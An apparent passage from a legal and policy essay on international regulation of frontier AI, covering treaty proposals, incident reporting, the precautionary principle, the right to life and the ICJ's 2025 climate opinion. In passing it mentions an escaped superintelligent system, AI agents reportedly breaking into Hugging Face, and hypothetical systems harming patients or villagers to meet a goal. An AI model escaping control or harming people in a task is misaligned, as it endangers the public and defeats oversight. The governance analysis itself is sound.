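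States without frontier models might object that a treaty would keep them permanently behind. GCSP notes that India and many poorer countries care most about who gets access to advanced AI. The unequal rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty caused similar resentment. A compute cap could be fairer if it applied equally to every country, but the leading countries would keep their existing models, chips and experts. Sharing the benefits of AI, for instance by giving poorer countries cheap access to medical AI, might persuade some of them to join.

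The Institute's draft is harder to defend against this objection. A state that had promised nothing could face "reasonable measures" to stop it from building AI. If those measures were trade restrictions, the state could complain of pressure, though not of an unusual kind. Any use of force would have to comply with the UN Charter. The draft's supporters can reply that states outside the treaty would threaten everyone's survival, but those states may not believe this. They would also have good reason to distrust the powerful states that had decided it for them.

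### Narrow measures before a comprehensive treaty

Chan told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". McGuire thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the two countries' relations allow.

GCSP draws a more hopeful lesson from civil aviation, nuclear safety and disease surveillance, where states began with practical steps to reduce particular risks and built larger systems later. The equivalent for AI would be a common list of extreme dangers, a compute threshold, tests before release, and a duty to report serious incidents within about 72 hours. Many governments are already introducing some of these rules at home. Similarly, Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin (2026), proposes that the American and Chinese governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

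This approach suits the current balance of interests. Reports and tests are much less burdensome than a cap, and neither requires Trump to believe that AI could kill everyone. But similar national rules are weak evidence that states will accept international ones. A government can change its own rules whenever it likes, and it may have chosen them because they don't restrict its companies much.

Narrow measures would lead to deeper ones only if they changed what governments believed or what they stood to gain. The ozone treaty did this by creating a market for substitutes. Incident reports might show a sceptical government that its systems were less reliable than it had thought, and joint work on testing could make later inspections easier to accept. But a few years without a serious incident could convince both governments that they needed no limits, even if the danger was growing.

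Supporters of the Institute's draft would answer that this is too slow. They think an escape of ASI "cannot be allowed to happen even once", which would mean governments could not learn from accidents as the aviation industry did. If they are right about the danger, narrow measures may fail to prevent that first escape. But a reluctant government would also have to believe in the danger before it signed their treaty, and reports from a working incident channel are among the few things that might persuade it.

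## Human rights and precaution as grounds for a duty to regulate AI

A government that refuses to sign any treaty on AI still has duties under customary international law and under the human rights treaties it has already joined. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that these duties already require states to reduce the risk that AI will cause human extinction. If they are right, the duty does not depend on whether regulation serves a state's interests, so it binds even a government that expects to win the AI race.

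Their argument has six steps:

1. There is some chance that advanced AI will cause human extinction, although experts disagree about how large it is.
2. Under the precautionary principle, states may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to put off measures against serious or irreversible harm.
3. This is a general principle of international law, and it applies beyond the environment.
4. The right to life requires states to protect people from threats to their lives, including threats from private companies.
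5. In the light of the precautionary principle, this duty covers grave threats even when their likelihood is uncertain.
6. States must therefore regulate the development of AI.

The first step is too weak, because almost any new technology has some chance of causing a disaster, and states can't have a duty to regulate all of them. However, the paper offers more than a bare possibility. It cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war this century. The survey shows only what researchers in one field believed, but it probably meets the test that an international tribunal set for deep-sea mining in 2011, which was that states must respond to "plausible indications of potential risks".

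### The disputed status of precaution

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which says that when damage could be serious or irreversible, states should not put off cost-effective measures just because the science is uncertain. Small island states had made the case for this in the climate talks a year earlier, when Vanuatu's ambassador said they could not wait for conclusive proof of climate change because "the proof, we fear, will kill us".

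Druzin and colleagues show that precaution has spread to other subjects. Treaties on chemicals and biotechnology include it, and World Trade Organization rules let governments restrict food imports provisionally when the evidence is incomplete. Courts in the European Union apply it to health and consumer safety.

But their footnotes also contain good evidence against the third step. In 1998 the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization (WTO) said that precaution still awaited authoritative formulation, at least outside environmental law. In 2006 a WTO panel found that no international court had authoritatively recognised precaution as a general or customary rule. The legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that in general international law it applied only to the environment. The United States argued in the 1998 case that precaution was an "approach" and not customary law, so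 it could claim to be a persistent objector if precaution became custom. The third step therefore seems more like a proposal for developing the law than a description of it.

Lawyers also disagree about whether precaution requires states to act or only permits them to. Suppose a country bans an untested foreign AI model. If precaution is a permission, the country can cite it to defend the ban, but if it is a duty, a neighbouring country that let its own companies release the same model may have broken the law. The 2011 tribunal supported reading precaution as a duty when it said that a state which ignored plausible risks would fail to meet its obligation of due diligence, meaning reasonable care.

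The strongest reading of the precautionary principle would require developers to prove that their products are safe. Druzin and colleagues find this logical for AI but accept that it lacks enough international support. In 2010, the International Court of Justice declined to shift the burden of proof in this way in a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over a pulp mill on their shared river. Requiring this proof could amount to a ban on frontier AI, since existing tests cannot certify that a model is safe.

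Precaution can also lead to deaths. Suppose a new model would help doctors save 100,000 people a year, and a safety review delays it by three months, so that 25,000 people die who would have been saved. If the review removed a 1 in 100,000 chance of human extinction, it would save 80,000 of the world's 8 billion people on average, and the delay would be worthwhile. If the chance was 1 in 1,000,000, the review would save 8,000 people on average, fewer than the delay would leave to die. Critics such as the law professor John McGinnis argue that the benefits of AI are certain while the danger is speculative. Cass Sunstein, a leading critic of the precautionary principle, accepts a large margin of safety against catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability, as long as governments choose the cheapest effective measures. His position supports tests and inspections of AI more than a long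 halt.

### How foreseeable a threat must be

The right to life appears in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights and in the main regional human rights treaties. It forbids states to kill people arbitrarily and requires them to protect people from other dangers. Companies have no direct duties under human rights law, so states have to control them through their own legislation.

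When someone complains that the police failed to stop a killer, the European Court of Human Rights asks whether the police knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. For dangerous activities and natural hazards, it requires governments to protect the public more generally. In a 2008 judgment about mudslides in Russia, the court said that states must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities. Druzin and colleagues reasonably think that AI resembles a dangerous activity more than an individual killer.

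Still, the hazards in these cases were much better understood than those of AI. In one case, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul in 1993 and killed 39 people, two years after experts had warned officials of this danger. A court could hold the government responsible without deciding what to do about a threat that experts dispute.

The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, uses a broader test of "reasonably foreseeable threats". Its 2019 guidance endorses precaution for environmental dangers but does not bind states. Druzin and colleagues point out that in 2022 the committee considered a threat to Torres Strait Islanders that was 10 to 15 years away. The outcome is less helpful to their argument. The committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to family life and culture but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect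 them.

Some AI threats are more foreseeable than others. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a government can hardly claim that it could not foresee a similar attack on a hospital. Developers already test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon. Human extinction is much harder to foresee, because nothing like it has happened and experts disagree about how it would happen. The fifth step is therefore strongest for smaller disasters. This may matter less than it seems, since secure laboratories and tests before release would reduce both kinds of risk.

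It is also unclear whether governments owe this duty to people abroad. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights said in 2017 that states can be responsible for serious harm abroad that originates in their territory. But in 2024 the European Court of Human Rights refused to hear a climate case that six young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because those countries had no jurisdiction over them. This difficulty matters less for a threat of extinction, which also endangers the people at home whom each government must protect.

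### Voeneky's case for a legitimate regime

In *Human Rights and Legitimate Governance of Existential and Global Catastrophic Risks* (2018), the German international lawyer Silja Voeneky asks what could support a worldwide system for controlling the extreme risks of new technology. She focuses on these risks because humans create them and so are fully responsible for the damage. In her view, earlier discussions had neglected human rights law as a starting point.

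Voeneky wants a regime that is legitimate as well as universal, and she considers whether legally binding human rights could be part of its basis. She seems to think that a regime needs principles that justify its decisions to the people it governs, and human rights are principles that states have already accepted as law. This would answer the scientists who say that "human society is incapable of defining what it wants". A regulator who stopped a dangerous experiment could appeal to the right to life instead of a personal opinion about how much risk is tolerable.

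Human rights are a good source of legitimacy, but they do not settle hard cases. The right to life supports both pausing the training of a dangerous model and using that model to cure diseases. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which Druzin and colleagues quote, encourages states to use AI to protect the right to life. Human rights can rule out some policies, such as secretly exposing one country's population to a risk for another's benefit, but they give much less guidance on how long a safety review should last.

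### The 2025 climate opinion

In July 2025 the International Court of Justice advised the UN General Assembly on what states must do about climate change. Carbon Brief's *ICJ* notes that the opinion is not binding but describes customary law that is. Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025) explains that the duties to prevent significant environmental harm and to cooperate therefore apply to every state, whichever climate treaties it has signed. According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*, the Court also held that states owe the duty of prevention erga omnes (to the international community as a whole), so a state can invoke it even if it has not been harmed.

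The duty of prevention requires a state to make a proper effort to prevent harm, but does not require it to succeed. The state has to pass suitable laws, enforce them against private companies, assess risks and sometimes consult other countries. How much it must do depends on how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and the state's resources. The Court rejected the view that the duty covers only direct harm from one country to another. It also adopted the 2011 tribunal's statement about plausible risks, which a commentary on Völkerrechtsblog describes as significant.

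Much of this reasoning would apply to AI. A small chance of an enormous disaster could justify a demanding standard of care. The states with the most money and expertise would have to do the most, so the United States and China would have greater duties than countries without frontier models. A state that learned of an escaped AI system might also have to warn others, even if it had not agreed to an incident channel.

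However, the Court was applying a duty to protect the environment. A virus that infected only humans, or an AI system that shut down power stations, would not obviously harm the environment in the legal sense. Lawyers could reply that the Court has described the environment as including "the very health of human beings". They could also rely on an older rule that does not concern the environment. In 1949, after mines in Albanian waters had damaged two British warships, the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate other states' rights. But the word "knowingly" makes this rule less useful against a danger that a government does not recognise.

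Scientists also agree much less about the risk of extinction from AI than about the risks of climate change. The Court called the standard of care for the climate "stringent" because the risk was "indisputably established", and it relied on reports by the UN's climate panel. Foster, in *The 2025 International Court of Justice Advisory Opinion on Obligations of States*, shows how closely the Court tied the standard to this science. The General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and a court would have much more to rely on if that panel eventually agreed on particular dangers.

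The Court could also use the climate treaties to work out what reasonable care involves. It said a state that fully complies with them probably meets most of its customary duties, while a state outside them has to show that its own policies are adequate. No treaty in force sets similar standards for frontier AI.

The opinion came out after Druzin and colleagues published their argument, and it weakens the argument in one way and helps it in another. The Court treated precaution as a guide to interpreting other duties, whereas their third step treats it as an independent general principle. But if ignoring a plausible risk already breaches the duty of prevention, they may not need that principle. They could argue instead that the duty of prevention covers harm from AI. Courts would still have to extend the law, but not as far.

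### A small set of rights for AI systems

A smaller set of human rights might be easier to use as a foundation for regulating AI. Bajgar and Horenovsky (2023), in *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation*, propose that all civilian AI systems should respect negative rights, which protect people from harmful interference. The state would remain responsible for positive rights, such as the right to education. Bajgar and Horenovsky would begin with rights that nearly every country accepts, such as the right to life and the protection of property.

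Under one proposal, a convention would list the protected rights and a system of courts would decide what violates them. Developers would train AI systems to predict these decisions and reject any plan that the courts would forbid. For example, a system told to cut a hospital's costs might generate a plan to turn off some ventilators at night. It would predict that a court would rule that this violated the right to life, so it would reject the plan and search for other savings.

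Although this short list is a thin foundation, it consists of shared values and not just common interests. Every government wants its own people to stay alive, but the right to life also covers people whose survival brings a government no benefit. Suppose an AI system could make a mine more profitable by poisoning a village in a distant country, and the mine's home government would suffer no penalty. That government would have no interest in stopping the poisoning, but the villagers would still have a right to life. The same is true of a dictator's political opponents.

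For human extinction, however, the right to life and the common interest in survival support the same rule. Governments that fear extinction already have a reason to limit AI, and those that dismiss the danger can accept the right to life without seeing any need for limits. The right adds most when governments accept that the risk exists but would rather impose it on others.

Agreement on the list would also hide disagreements about what it requires. Governments that recognise the right to life disagree about the death penalty and police use of force. Bajgar and Horenovsky would leave such questions to the courts, but the United States and China would then have to accept the same judges. Their proposal also leaves out military AI, which these two governments would be least willing to put under a court's control.

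### What the duty could do without a treaty

People could ask courts to enforce a duty that already exists. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court relied partly on the right to life when it ordered the government to cut the country's emissions by 25% from their 1990 level. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an association of older Swiss women who said their government was doing too little about climate change. Druzin and colleagues hope for similar cases about AI.

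Such cases would mostly reach governments other than the United States and China, the two that matter most for AI. The United States has joined the Covenant on Civil and Political Rights but does not let individuals complain to the Human Rights Committee, and China has signed the covenant without ratifying it. Neither accepts the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. The General Assembly could still ask that court for an advisory opinion on AI without either country's consent. This might be the most useful legal step available, since it would give other governments an authoritative statement to cite.

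The duty could also affect how lawyers read existing treaties. For instance, a lawyer could cite the right to life to argue that the Council of Europe's AI convention already applies while a company is training a model that can design viruses.

Precaution could also help a government defend its own safety rules against a trade complaint. In 2001 the World Trade Organization upheld France's ban on asbestos and said that governments may rely on a respected minority of scientists. But the European Union lost the 1998 case over its ban on beef from hormone-treated cattle because it had not based the ban on a proper risk assessment. A country that wanted to keep out a foreign AI model would be wise to study the model's risks first.

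The climate opinion also gives grounds for pressing states to negotiate. The International Court of Justice said that states do not have to conclude treaties, but must make good-faith efforts to find suitable forms of collective action. Experience with nuclear weapons suggests that such a duty may not achieve much. In 1996 the Court said that states must negotiate nuclear disarmament in good faith and bring the talks to a conclusion. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested nuclear bombs, later sued Britain, India and Pakistan for failing to do so. In 2016 the Court dismissed all three cases without deciding whether the countries had broken the law.

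A general duty to regulate AI sets no limit on computing power. The Dutch judges could order a 25% cut in emissions because scientists and governments had already endorsed a range of 25 to 40% for developed countries. Judges would have no such figure for AI, because the proposed thresholds are so far apart. Druzin and colleagues leave the form of regulation open. The duty also does not give foreign inspectors access to data centres, so each government would have to trust the others' accounts of what they were doing.

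A government cannot legally avoid the duty just by denying the risk, because the Court treated the existence of a significant risk as an objective question. But a government that no court can hold to account will in practice judge its own conduct. It could cite the experts who agree with it and describe a voluntary testing scheme as reasonable care.

Druzin and colleagues recognise that states face a prisoner's dilemma over AI and hope that shared rules will help them escape it. A duty that is hard to enforce does little to change what each state gains by racing. The duty might damage the reputation of a government that ignored the danger, but a government that expects a decisive advantage could accept that.
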